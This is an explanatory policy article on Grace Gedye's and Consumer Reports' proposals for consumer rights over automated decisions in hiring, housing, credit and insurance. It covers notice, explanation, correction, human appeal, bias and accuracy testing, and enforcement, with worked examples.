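# Grace Gedye's framework of consumer rights for algorithmic decisions

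## What Gedye proposes and which decisions it covers

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends people in order to make a decision about them or help someone else make one. Employers use such systems to sort résumés, landlords to screen tenants, insurers to set premiums and hospitals to pick out patients for extra care. Some run on machine learning, while others apply a fixed formula that few people would call AI. American statutes often call these systems "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT. Consumer advocates worry mostly about consequential decisions, which strongly affect whether, or on what terms, a person gets things like work, housing, credit, insurance, education or health care. A consequential decision that goes against the person, such as a refusal or a worse price, is an adverse decision. Usually one company, the developer,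 makes the software and another, the deployer, uses it on people.

Grace Gedye works on algorithmic decision systems for Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumer protection. A 2026 Consumer Reports press release lists Gedye as a senior policy analyst, though the organisation's staff page still lists "policy analyst". Gedye previously covered economic and technology policy for CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation in California. Gedye's articles for Consumer Reports cover topics including California's rules on automated decisions and New York City's hiring law.

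Across testimony, interviews and position papers, Gedye and Consumer Reports have asked for six protections. Before a consequential decision, a person should learn that an automated decision system will play a part and how it will judge them (notice). After an adverse decision, the company should give its reasons (explanation), let the person fix wrong personal data (correction) and have a human review the case (appeal). They also want systems tested for bias and accuracy before they go on the market and periodically afterwards. Companies that ignore these duties should face enforcement by the state or by the people they harmed.

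Gedye has never published the six as one named framework, and the list changes from document to document. In written testimony to New York legislators in September 2024, Consumer Reports' *Ensuring consumer protection & safety relating to the use of artificial intelligence*, Gedye asked for notice, explanation, correction and independent testing. The testimony listed neither an appeal nor a private right of action, which lets harmed people sue a company themselves. Consumer Reports' August 2025 position paper, *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems*, includes both. It states the organisation's position and lists Gedye as the contact. In October 2025, Gedye gave a presentation in New Mexico with Matt Scherer, senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties in digital life. The list in their presentation, *Safeguards to Ensure that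 Artificial Intelligence is a Net Benefit to Consumers*, differs from both earlier lists.

| Protection | Consumer Reports, New York testimony, 2024 | Consumer Reports, position paper, 2025 | Gedye and Scherer, joint slides, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That a tool is in use, and how it evaluates people | Actionable information before the decision | Purpose, role in the decision, data sources, what the system measures and how |
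| Explanation | Key factors, plus steps to improve the outcome | Actionable information after the decision | Personal data used and principal reasons |
| Correction | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Appeal | Not listed | Yes | Human review |
| Testing | Independent testers, before and after release | Companies test before release and periodically | Impact assessments (documented reviews of a system's risks) |
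| Enforcement | No private right of action listed | Private right of action, or well-funded state enforcement | Preferably a private right of action |

Gedye already wanted a right to appeal before leaving it out in Texas and New York, so its omission means little. Gedye's testimony to a Texas senate committee a month before New York, Consumer Reports' *Senate Business & Commerce Committee's Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also covered only notice, explanation and correction. But in May 2024, in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Talking Tech with Grace Gedye and Matt Scherer On AI Governance* (2024), Gedye had named explanation, correction and appeal as the parts of Colorado's new law that other states should copy, and regretted the exemptions that weakened the appeal. Gedye does not ask for a private right of action in any of these 2024 statements.

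Gedye's examples of these decisions in the interview were hiring, tenant screening, extra medical care, car insurance premiums and rent. The New York testimony adds loans, promotions and rising utility bills. The decisions therefore include what people pay as well as what they can get. Gedye wants more than disclosure for personalised pricing in shops, where a retailer uses personal data to set what each customer pays. In the 2026 press release, Gedye argued that shoppers should not have to read a notice on every item and that lawmakers should prohibit the practice.

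### The case for acting

Gedye mainly argues that people cannot contest errors in systems they do not know about. As evidence, Gedye recounts in Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* how rejected rental applicants sued companies such as RentGrow and CoreLogic after discovering that tenant-screening software had confused them with someone who had a similar name and a criminal record. In the interview, Gedye said that such errors came to light only because of existing consumer credit laws. Where those laws do not apply, the same mix-up could keep someone from getting a job interview, and nobody outside the company would find out.

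Algorithmic decisions probably affect a large number of people. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, that as many as 83% of employers, and 99% of Fortune 500 companies, used algorithms to help in hiring. The estimate is an upper limit and covers everything from keyword filters to scored video interviews.

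Gedye's testimony and Consumer Reports' papers repeatedly cite three failures. The first involved Curious Thing, which its maker marketed as an AI job interview assessment. When MIT Technology Review tried it in 2021, the tester answered every question in German and received 6 out of 9 for English competency. The second involved a résumé screener, described by Quartz in 2018, that identified having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the best predictors of job performance. The third appeared in a 2019 paper in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for additional care. The hospitals wanted to know who would become sickest, but the algorithm predicted who would cost the most, and the result was biased against Black patients. Spending is a poor measure of illness wherever one group gets less care for the same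 condition, because patients who go without treatment cost less and so appear healthier.

These systems all predate the language models that companies now build into such products, and three anecdotes are not enough to estimate an error rate for the software of 2026. They do show that a score can look respectable while measuring the wrong thing. Journalists found the faults in the Curious Thing interview by taking it themselves, and independent researchers found those in the hospital algorithm. But a rejected applicant or a patient passed over for extra care sees only the outcome, and would have had no reason to suspect the score.

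Gedye and Scherer know that their case has a serious gap. The errors they can cite come mostly from places where the law already requires disclosure or where an outsider happened to gain access. These examples don't show how often hidden systems make errors, or whether a human clerk would confuse two people with the same name just as often. Scherer said in the interview that industry groups conclude legislators should wait to see how the tools affect people before regulating them. Scherer called this a catch-22, because the evidence will never arrive without disclosure rules. Gedye agreed, adding that even researchers who want to study these products lack the basic information. This is a good argument for requiring notice, since a disclosure rule produces the evidence sceptics ask for, but it is a weaker argument for the more expensive duties. Scherer conceded that one could argue it was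 too early for bans or very strict pre-deployment requirements, but did not accept that argument.

### What people say they want

Consumer Reports also has survey evidence from May 2024, when NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,022 US adults on its behalf. Respondents were asked to imagine that an AI program or algorithm had determined whether they would get a job interview. 83% would want to know specifically what information about them the program had used, and no demographic or political group fell below 75%. If the program had relied in part on incorrect information, 91% would want the opportunity to correct it. According to Consumer Reports' *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms*, 45% would be "very uncomfortable" with a program having a role in a job interview, and 39% with one that screened them as tenants.

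The 91% figure is less impressive than it looks because the question describes an error that has already hurt the respondent and offers a free remedy. It is more surprising that 9% did not say yes. Such answers show that demand is broad and crosses party lines, which matters to legislators, but they don't show whether people would read a notice, use a right to correction, or accept a slower or more expensive loan in exchange.

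Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) also found that 92% of 4,073 adults at least somewhat agreed that they want companies to tell them when AI is involved in their financial services. The survey team also asked what people would want to know about a loan refusal, once for a decision made with AI and once for a decision made by people alone. The top answer both times was a full list of factors and their weights, with 63% for the AI decision and 61% for the human one. People seem to want reasons for a refusal whether or not AI was involved. That supports the right to an explanation but weakens the idea that AI is what makes the right necessary.

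People may be more uneasy about automated decisions they imagine than about ones they have experienced. In the same survey, only 20% said they would be comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgage applications. Among people who believed they had already been through an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive about it and 34% negative. The two groups are not comparable, though, because the second includes only people who knew, or thought they knew, that a machine was involved.

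The most recent figures come from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. In that survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. On hiring, 34% would let AI assist without making the final call, and fewer than one in ten would let it decide without human supervision. The researchers reweighted a non-random online sample to match the population, so the exact percentages are less reliable than NORC's. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about what they would get by guessing. They can want to be told about AI use without knowing much about what a useful notice would contain.

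Voss (2026), in *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias*, reports a poll for The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition. It found 75% support for making companies prove that their systems do not discriminate, and 66% support for testing the systems for bias before use. Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose proof of fairness, so the lower figure is probably more informative.

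### Which systems count

The six protections apply only to systems that meet the law's definition of a covered system, and Gedye and Scherer have spent a good deal of effort on a few words in that definition.

Their argument appeared in Politico Magazine in April 2024. As Robertson reports in *The limits of state AI legislation*, they objected that many state bills covered only systems "specifically developed" to be "controlling" or "substantial" factors in a decision. With that wording, they wrote, "companies could completely evade the law simply by putting fine print" in their technical documentation or marketing materials saying that the product was not designed to be the main reason for a decision and that customers should use it only under human supervision.

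For example, software might rank 1,000 job applicants by scoring their résumés. The recruiter is free to interview anyone but departs from the software's recommendation in only ten cases. The developer's manual describes the score as an aid to human judgement.

If the law covers only tools that the developer designed as a controlling factor, it doesn't cover this one, because coverage depends on the manual, regardless of how the recruiter uses the tool. The 990 applicants whose outcomes matched the recommendation get no notice, explanation or chance to correct anything.

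A legislature could drop the reference to design and ask whether the score is a controlling factor in practice. This test is better because it takes the recruiter's habits into account. But the employer is the first to judge its own conduct, and it can claim that the recruiter read every file and happened to agree with the score. A recruiter who agrees in 99% of cases may be lazy, or may be careful and have an excellent tool. Telling which is true takes other evidence, such as how long the recruiter spent on each file or whether the recruiter saw the score before forming a view. The employer holds all of this evidence, and the applicant does not know that there was a score. Replacing "controlling" with "substantial" would lower the bar, and an honest employer would probably admit that this score meets it, but the employer would still be judging its own conduct.

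Gedye's New York testimony avoids the problem because its only test is whether a company uses an algorithmic tool "to help make a consequential decision". The résumé score meets that test no matter how diligent the recruiter is.

Exemptions for human involvement raise the same difficulty. The R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work* describes a group of state bills that waived their requirements where there was "sufficient human review", and notes consumer groups' complaint that one person rubber-stamping the output would be enough. Gedye and Scherer's slides support that complaint by quoting an investigation of the health insurer Cigna, which found that its doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. The slides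 give these figures second-hand and do not include a response from Cigna. If the figures are right, a doctor signed every denial, so a law that exempted decisions with a human in the loop could have exempted all of them.

A second, weaker example in the slides shows the dispute from the applicant's side. Workday, which sells recruiting software, responded to a discrimination lawsuit by stating that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep "full control and human oversight". The plaintiff described applying for a job at 12:55 a.m. and receiving a rejection 55 minutes later, when a recruiter was unlikely to be working. The timing does not prove that Workday's software made the choice, since the employer might have set a simple rule of its own, and an applicant cannot find out which happened.

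A company can get the exemption with a nominal reviewer, who costs much less than careful human review, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. Without the exemption, though, fewer companies might pay for careful review. Gedye and Scherer would have the law require both transparency and human supervision, so that a company cannot substitute one for the other.

Critics of these laws fear the opposite problem, a definition so wide that it covers ordinary software. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Thierer complains that Colorado's 2024 law would in effect add a layer of oversight to "all algorithmic systems", and quotes Governor Jared Polis, who signed it, on the "complex compliance regime" it would create. The worry is fair, because Gedye's wording covers even a spreadsheet in which a landlord with two flats ranks applicants by dividing income by rent. The spreadsheet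 is an algorithmic tool that helps to make a consequential decision.

How bad that would be depends on which duties the law imposes. The landlord could give notice by adding a line to the advertisement and could explain a decision in one sentence, because the whole formula is on the screen. Requiring independent testing for bias before use would be absurd. Gedye and Scherer seem to see the difference, since they ask for a broad definition "particularly with respect to disclosure", but in their slides they do not propose lighter duties for simple tools or small firms. A legislature could require notice and explanation for every tool that helps to make a consequential decision, and require the expensive testing only for widely sold products. Exempting spreadsheets by name would be riskier, because an employer can paste a developer's scores into a spreadsheet and sort by them.

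## What the consumer is owed: notice, explanation, correction and human appeal

Gedye's rental example from the 2024 interview with the Center for Democracy & Technology is a good test of the four individual rights. A landlord's screening software confuses an applicant for a flat with someone of the same name who has a criminal record, and the landlord turns the applicant down.

### Notice before the decision

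The applicant should get a notice before the landlord runs the software. Gedye and Scherer want it to cover what the system is for, its part in the decision, what kinds of data it uses and where they come from, and what it measures and how. For the flat, the landlord might need four sentences to explain that a named screening product is used to judge whether tenants will pay and keep to the lease, that the product searches court records by name, that it gives each applicant a score out of 100, and that the landlord refuses anyone below 60.

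An applicant with a common surname who is told that a landlord's screening product matches people by name alone could send a date of birth and previous addresses with the application. "We may use AI to process your application" would be just as true but wouldn't help the applicant. Gedye and Scherer's slides list requirements for such vague notices among the things legislators should avoid, because these notices leave out which system a company uses, when, and on what data. They have regulators and the public in mind as well as the applicant. If a regulator learns that a product matches people by name alone, it can use notices that name the product to identify the landlords using it.

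Consumers may also get no notice if the requirement is too narrow. In Consumer Reports' *House Bill 2094* (2025), a letter to Virginia senators, Gedye objected to a bill that required notice only when a company used a system "to interact with a consumer". Rental applicants usually deal with the landlord and never touch the software, so they would not be notified. Someone interviewed by a chatbot would be notified, even though that person can already see that a system is being used. Gedye proposed requiring notice whenever a company uses the system to make the decision or as a substantial factor in it.

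Even a good notice doesn't prevent the mix-up. The applicant doesn't know the namesake exists, and can't easily go elsewhere if most local landlords screen the same way. The notice is more useful after the refusal, because the applicant knows from it that there is a system to ask about.

The Maryland Chamber of Commerce, a business group with more than 7,000 members and partners, called the disclosure duties in a similar Maryland bill burdensome. Writing the notice is probably easy, since every applicant gets the same one. A small landlord may find it harder to learn what the product measures, which is a reason to put part of the duty on developers. According to Gedye's testimony in Consumer Reports' *SB 936* (2025), the Maryland bill did this by requiring developers to share information with the companies that buy their products.

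### Reasons after a refusal

After the landlord says no, the applicant should get an explanation. In the New York testimony, Consumer Reports' *Ensuring consumer protection & safety relating to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), Gedye said the explanation should be specific and accurate, and must at a minimum be clear enough for the person to tell whether the decision relied on wrong information. It should also include steps the person can take to get a better result. Consumer Reports and a dozen other groups also asked for "actionable" explanations in a joint letter on Colorado's law, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024).

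To pass Gedye's minimum test, a landlord who rejects an applicant over a criminal record has to show the record itself, with the offence, the court, the date and the details that the software matched. "You did not meet our screening criteria" fails the test. "Criminal record" is better, because an applicant with no record will know at once that something is wrong. But if the applicant has one minor conviction and the software has found a namesake's burglary, the applicant will assume that the landlord means the minor conviction and give up.

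American lenders have had a similar duty for about half a century. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published by Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes an argument from the act's 1976 legislative history that refused borrowers benefit from knowing the actual reason, such as a recent change of job. Regulation B, which implements the act, does not let lenders cite only "internal standards" or a failed credit score, according to the text quoted on BankersOnline. Lenders also cannot just tick the closest reason on a standard form. The regulation's appendix, as copied on CustomsMobile, gives the example of a lender that counts only references from banks. It must write "insufficient bank references" because "insufficient credit references" would mislead.

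Gedye cites this law as a precedent but adds that the notices are "still often insufficient in practice". The testimony doesn't say why, but one likely reason is in *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the borrower, so it may write only "length of residence". A borrower who has lived at one address for nine years, but whose file shows nine months, could not spot the error from that notice. The notice would be lawful but would fail Gedye's minimum test. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, whereas people in Consumer Reports' financial survey most wanted the full list.

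Lenders also have some choice over which reasons to give. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick them from a points-based score. The lender can compare the borrower's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. With made-up figures and a pass mark of 72, the two methods might look like this:

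| Factor | Refused borrower | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | 35 |
| Total | 55 | 73 | 97 |

The first method gives length of residence as the main reason, with a shortfall of 15 points, while the second gives payment history, with a shortfall of 20. Both reasons are accurate, but a borrower who gained all 15 points for length of residence would reach only 70 and be refused again. An accurate reason for a refusal can therefore be poor advice on how to get accepted, so Gedye is right to ask for the reason and the advice separately.

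### Tools too complex to explain

Gedye's boldest proposal, which she made to New York legislators, is that companies should not use a tool for consequential decisions if it is too complex for them to explain its results in a way that passes these tests. Consumer Reports' *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations* includes the same rule, so the proposal is also the organisation's position.

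Gedye took the idea from credit law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they could not use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). A year later, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not fit.

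CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn together, and the notice did not dispute the documents' content or conclusions, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

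The duty comes from the act and from Regulation B, and the withdrawal left both in place. CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) reports that a lawyer for a credit union trade group said the first circular contained no new interpretation of the regulation. If so, withdrawing it did not change what the regulation requires. A lender that must give accurate reasons but cannot because of its model still breaks the rule every time it refuses someone. The Bureau may also have renewed its warning. Liput (2026), who heads a firm that sells risk management tools, reports in the column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that a new circular of May 5, 2026 applies the same duty to lenders with complex algorithms.

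The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. The three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't concern reasons for refusal, but one of them makes an explanation less useful. It removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended to discriminate. A borrower may still learn which factor led to the refusal, but has less chance of challenging that factor as discriminatory.

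One objection to Gedye's rule is that an opaque model may be more accurate. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, has argued that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should choose their own uses for it. If a complex model approves reliable borrowers whom a simple one would refuse, banning the complex model hurts those borrowers.

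Suppose a simple screening tool wrongly refuses eight of every 100 good tenants, and an opaque one wrongly refuses five. The simple tool's refusals come with reasons that people can check. If three of the eight use those reasons to get the decision reversed, both tools leave five good tenants wrongly refused. If more than three do, the simple tool is better for tenants. The argument therefore depends on how much accuracy the simpler tool gives up and how many mistakes people manage to fix. Gedye's testimony doesn't include figures for either.

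The loss of accuracy may often be small. Gedye and Scherer cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI has improved quickly at recognising faces and generating text but not at predicting social outcomes, such as who will do well in a job. Developers' claims are weak evidence of accuracy. Gedye's Maryland testimony mentions a tool that many hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It turned out to be far less accurate than its maker had claimed, and only slightly better than a coin toss. The objection is probably strongest for credit, because lenders have decades of repayment records to learn from.

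A harder problem is that a company can appear to comply by keeping its opaque model and using a second program to produce reasons for its decisions. Such programs commonly change one input at a time and measure how far the score moves. Suppose the screening software refuses anyone with either a criminal record or an eviction, and the mix-up has put both of the namesake's on the applicant's file. Removing either one alone doesn't change the refusal, because the other remains, so the second program rates both as irrelevant. It may instead cite income, which moves the score slightly, and the applicant then receives a clear, specific and actionable explanation that is false.

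Better techniques test inputs in combination, but 30 inputs, each either included or left out, make over a billion combinations, so in practice the results are estimates. Gedye's rule requires explanations to be accurate, but this is the one requirement the applicant cannot check, because a false explanation reads just like a true one. Someone with access to the model could check by changing the inputs given as reasons and seeing whether the decision changes.

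Read strictly, Gedye's wording would also forbid some simple tools because their explanations aren't actionable. An insurer can fully explain that it charges a customer more for being 19, but the customer can't change their age. Legislators could avoid this by requiring companies to suggest next steps only when the consumer can do something to change the result.

### Correcting the data

With a proper explanation, the applicant can see that the burglary belongs to someone else and can send proof. Existing law already helps in some cases. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* (2026), a consumer guide, explains that someone refused because of a tenant report should learn which company supplied it, and can then request a free copy within 60 days and dispute it. But these rights depend on where the information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*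 (2026) notes that when lenders review a borrower's rental history, the borrower's rights differ according to how the lender got the record. A general right to correction would apply regardless of the source.

Federal guidance on this kind of error has also shrunk. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew, among other documents, its guidance on matching people to records by name alone, on background screening and on investigating disputes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which that guidance interpreted, remains in force.

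Correcting the file does not by itself change the decision. If the landlord deletes the burglary after letting the flat to someone else, the applicant gains nothing this time. The screening company will also sell the next landlord a report with the same mistake if the first landlord fixes only its own copy. A useful right to correction would therefore require the landlord to decide again and to send the correction to the screening company. Gedye also wants a ban on retaliation against people who use these rights, which matters to a tenant who hopes to apply to the same landlord again.

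Correcting data doesn't help a consumer when the data are accurate but the software draws the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose the criminal record really is the applicant's, for a fare-dodging offence 15 years ago, and the software treats it as a sign that the applicant will not pay rent. The applicant has no error to correct. In the hospital case, a patient's recorded spending could be accurate, and the algorithm would still have wrongly treated low spending as a sign of good health. Correction also doesn't help an applicant who is at a disadvantage for not being named Jared, because the name on file is correct.

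If the software recorded a "71% probable match" with the namesake, that could be either wrong information about the applicant or the correct output of a bad formula. A company would prefer the second interpretation and could argue for it under Colorado's 2026 bill, which the Colorado General Assembly summarises as covering "factually incorrect personal data".

### Appeal to a human

An appeal can deal with both kinds of mistake, because a person can see that an old fare-dodging offence has little to do with paying rent. But it works only if the reviewer does more than confirm the score. Gedye warned in her Maryland testimony that people tend to treat automated systems as authoritative and defer to them even when they suspect a malfunction. She cited a 2008 law review article by Danielle Keats Citron, which is too old to tell us much about how often reviewers defer to today's software. Even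 without that deference, a reviewer in a hurry can rubber-stamp a decision, as Cigna doctors did with denials.

The joint letter on Colorado's law calls for an appeal "to a human decision-maker" but does not specify what that person must do. In the rental case, the reviewer would need the court record and the applicant's proof of identity, because the score alone does not show the mix-up. The reviewer should form a view before seeing the score, which would otherwise influence it. The reviewer also needs enough time to read the file and the authority to offer the flat. If the landlord had to give written reasons for upholding a refusal, a regulator could later tell whether anyone had read the applicant's evidence.

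Human appeal costs money, though perhaps less than companies fear. If a recruiter turned down 990 of 1,000 applicants, one in 20 of those rejected appealed, and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 16 hours. That is a real burden for one vacancy, but far less than the 330 hours it would take to review every rejection.

Gedye complained in the interview that exceptions made Colorado's right to appeal "much weaker than I would like to see". Under one such exception, in the Virginia and Maryland bills, a company can refuse an appeal when it "is not in the best interest of the consumer". The company would make that judgment itself, and it has an incentive to decide against an appeal. Gedye argues that consumers are better judges of their own interests and can choose not to appeal. Waiting for a review may be dangerous in rare cases, such as urgent medical care, so Gedye supported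 an amendment in Maryland that kept the exception only for risks to the consumer's life or safety.

The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318*, proposed in 2025, would have narrowed the right to appeal further, limiting it to decisions that were neither "time-limited" nor "competitive". Decisions about a flat with several applicants could well be both, and so could decisions about most jobs. The exception addresses a real difficulty, because once someone else has signed the lease, a successful appeal cannot give the applicant that flat without taking it from a tenant who did nothing wrong. But the landlord could still offer the next vacancy and clear the applicant's record. Under a blanket exception, applicants would lose those remedies too, in the kinds of decision that Gedye most often uses as examples.

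### Trade secrets and waiting for evidence

Companies can also defeat these rights by claiming that the information is secret. The Virginia bill let them withhold trade secrets and "other confidential or proprietary information". Gedye wanted to delete the second category, which could cover almost anything, and to stop companies from withholding trade secrets from the state's attorney general, who does not compete with them. Gedye did not ask in the letter for companies to reveal trade secrets to consumers. In later slides, Gedye and Scherer took a harder line, listing trade-secret exemptions among the loopholes that legislators should avoid.

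The Virginia position seems better. The applicant in the rental case needs to see a court record, which is not a trade secret. Lenders already give reasons without publishing their formulas. If every explanation included exact weights and thresholds, a competitor could collect a few hundred of them and work out much of the model. Applicants could also learn to game it, which would do little harm if they paid off debts but more if they added irrelevant details, such as lacrosse, to their résumés. Companies can give consumers the personal data and main reasons, and give the formula to the attorney general.

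The other general objection is that legislators should wait for evidence of harm, which Scherer called a catch-22. In her Maryland testimony, Gedye explained why that evidence stays hidden without disclosure. The owner of a toaster knows when it explodes, but the developer of a predictive system can usually keep a failure quiet, and even the company using the system may not know. Scherer added that legislators need the disclosed information for later decisions, such as whether tools that judge job applicants by their faces have enough science behind them to stay in use.

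The four rights would produce some of that evidence, but it would need careful reading. If 1,000 applicants are refused, 40 appeal and ten win, a quarter of appeals succeed. Assuming the reviewers are right, at least 1% of the refusals were mistakes, and the true figure could be far higher because 960 people never appealed. Companies would also hold these counts, and letters to individual applicants are not a dataset. In her New York testimony, Gedye therefore also asks for vetted researchers to have access to the tools.

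Waiting makes more sense for the ban on unexplainable tools than for the other duties, because nobody yet knows how much the ban would reduce accuracy. But developers could find out by comparing opaque and simple models on past cases, without using either on new applicants.

When Colorado's legislature passed its law in 2024, Gedye said in Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* that the law's real measure would be "whether consumers can easily make use of their new rights". Counts of corrections and appeals are not enough to show this, because a landlord who receives no correction requests may have accurate data or may have sent notices that nobody understood.

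## Making companies comply: testing, audits and enforcement

Suppose a tenant-screening product wrongly refuses 10 in every 100 reliable Black applicants and 5 in every 100 reliable white ones. Each refused applicant gets an accurate explanation, finds no mistake in the file and may lose an appeal to a reviewer who looks at one case at a time. None of them can tell that the product makes this error twice as often with Black applicants, because that requires comparing thousands of outcomes. In comments to a federal agency, Consumer Reports (2023) argued that independent testing and similar checks offer "systemic protections that individual rights cannot provide on their own". Such checks can also catch a fault before it hurts anyone, whereas applicants can appeal only after they have been refused.

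A fault in software also affects more people than one person's bias could. Bedayn (2024), in *Colorado becomes first state to try to regulate AI’s hidden role*, quotes the civil rights lawyer Christine Webber, who points out that a biased recruiter can read only so many résumés in a day. The same reach makes testing worthwhile, because correcting a widely sold product helps everyone it scores afterwards.

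### Who should do the testing

In the New York testimony for Consumer Reports, Gedye asked for three kinds of scrutiny. Developers would assess the risks of their own tools at every stage of development. Independent testers would check the tools for bias and accuracy, before release and regularly afterwards. Vetted public-interest researchers would also get access.

A developer's own impact assessment can draw on the training data, the code and every abandoned version. Amazon's engineers discovered that a recruiting tool they were building marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess captain". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and Amazon scrapped it. An outsider who saw only the scores might have needed hundreds of test résumés to find that word. But a developer also decides what to look for, and it loses money if it finds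 a reason not to sell. Bedayn reports that labour unions and academics doubted Colorado's 2024 law because it relied on companies to assess themselves. The state has since removed that duty.

Independent testers, who have no product to sell, can check a developer's claims. But if they test a product before release, they have to guess how customers will use it. A developer might recommend interviewing everyone who scores above 50, while an employer might interview only those above 90, where the gap between groups could be much wider. Testing after release can use real applicants and real cut-offs. However, the company being tested usually chooses and pays the tester, and can switch to a more lenient one the next year. Consumer Reports therefore wants regulators to oversee the auditors and tests to follow common standards.

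Researchers choose their own questions, can compare rival products and can publish what they find. Consumer Reports' *New Paper* describes four methods they use. They can read a system's code, collect results from volunteers, gather public data automatically, or create fake users and see how the system treats them. With the last method, a researcher could send a tenant-screening product pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their names. That would reveal unequal treatment, but it couldn't show whether the product is accurate, because invented applicants have no rent payments to compare with its predictions.

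Such research carries legal risks because it may violate a company's terms of service or anti-hacking laws. Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying the advertisements its users see. Gedye asked legislators to protect good-faith research from anti-hacking laws and to ban contract terms that unfairly stop researchers from auditing algorithms for bias.

### The impact ratio

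The most common bias measure in hiring compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, or 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which is known as the four-fifths rule. The ratio alone can't establish whether a tool discriminates illegally.

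The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants at random would advance men and women at about the same rate, for a ratio close to 1, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the good applicants it rejected. The interview software that gave a high English score to someone speaking German could make that mistake equally often for both sexes. Consumer Reports therefore asks for accuracy tests as well as bias tests.

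Accuracy is harder to test because an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. If a résumé screener turns away everyone without lacrosse experience, the employer can never learn from its own data that some of them would have been excellent. A tester could get around this by having the employer hire a few applicants regardless of their scores, but few employers would volunteer.

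### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

Gedye wants companies to be required to look for less discriminatory algorithms that work about as well, and to use them. The proposal assumes such algorithms usually exist. An invented example shows how they can. A lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 50 in each group would repay.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 60 (50 would repay, 10 would not) | 50 (45 would repay, 5 would not) |
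| Women approved | 40 (all would repay) | 50 (45 would repay, 5 would not) |
| Good borrowers refused | 10 | 10 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 10 | 10 |
| Impact ratio | 40/60 = 0.67 | 50/50 = 1 |

Both models make 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, so if the lender looks only at accuracy, it may pick Model A without knowing about the difference.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that there are almost always several models that perform equally well, because the same number of errors can fall on different people. Developers already train many versions of a model and compare their accuracy, so they could compare the gaps between groups at the same time. Black and colleagues cite the work of an independent monitor of Upstart, which uses machine learning to underwrite loans. Even with a limited search, the monitor found models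 that performed comparably and had less unequal results.

They also explain why the company should be the one to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Under American disparate impact law, a plaintiff first shows that a practice has unequal effects, and the company can then defend it with a legitimate business reason. The plaintiff can still win by proposing an alternative that serves the same purpose with less unequal effects. For software, that would mean building a rival model without the company's data, which few rejected borrowers could do.

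The duty has limits, some of which Black and colleagues acknowledge. When a model makes few errors, there is little room to move them around, and a search costs money. Moving errors also leaves some people worse off. Model A approves all 50 men who would repay, while Model B refuses five of them. Model B is fairer overall, but those five men would probably disagree. Legislators would also have to decide how much accuracy a company must give up. Requiring Model B is easy when both models make 20 mistakes, but much harder if Model B makes 24.

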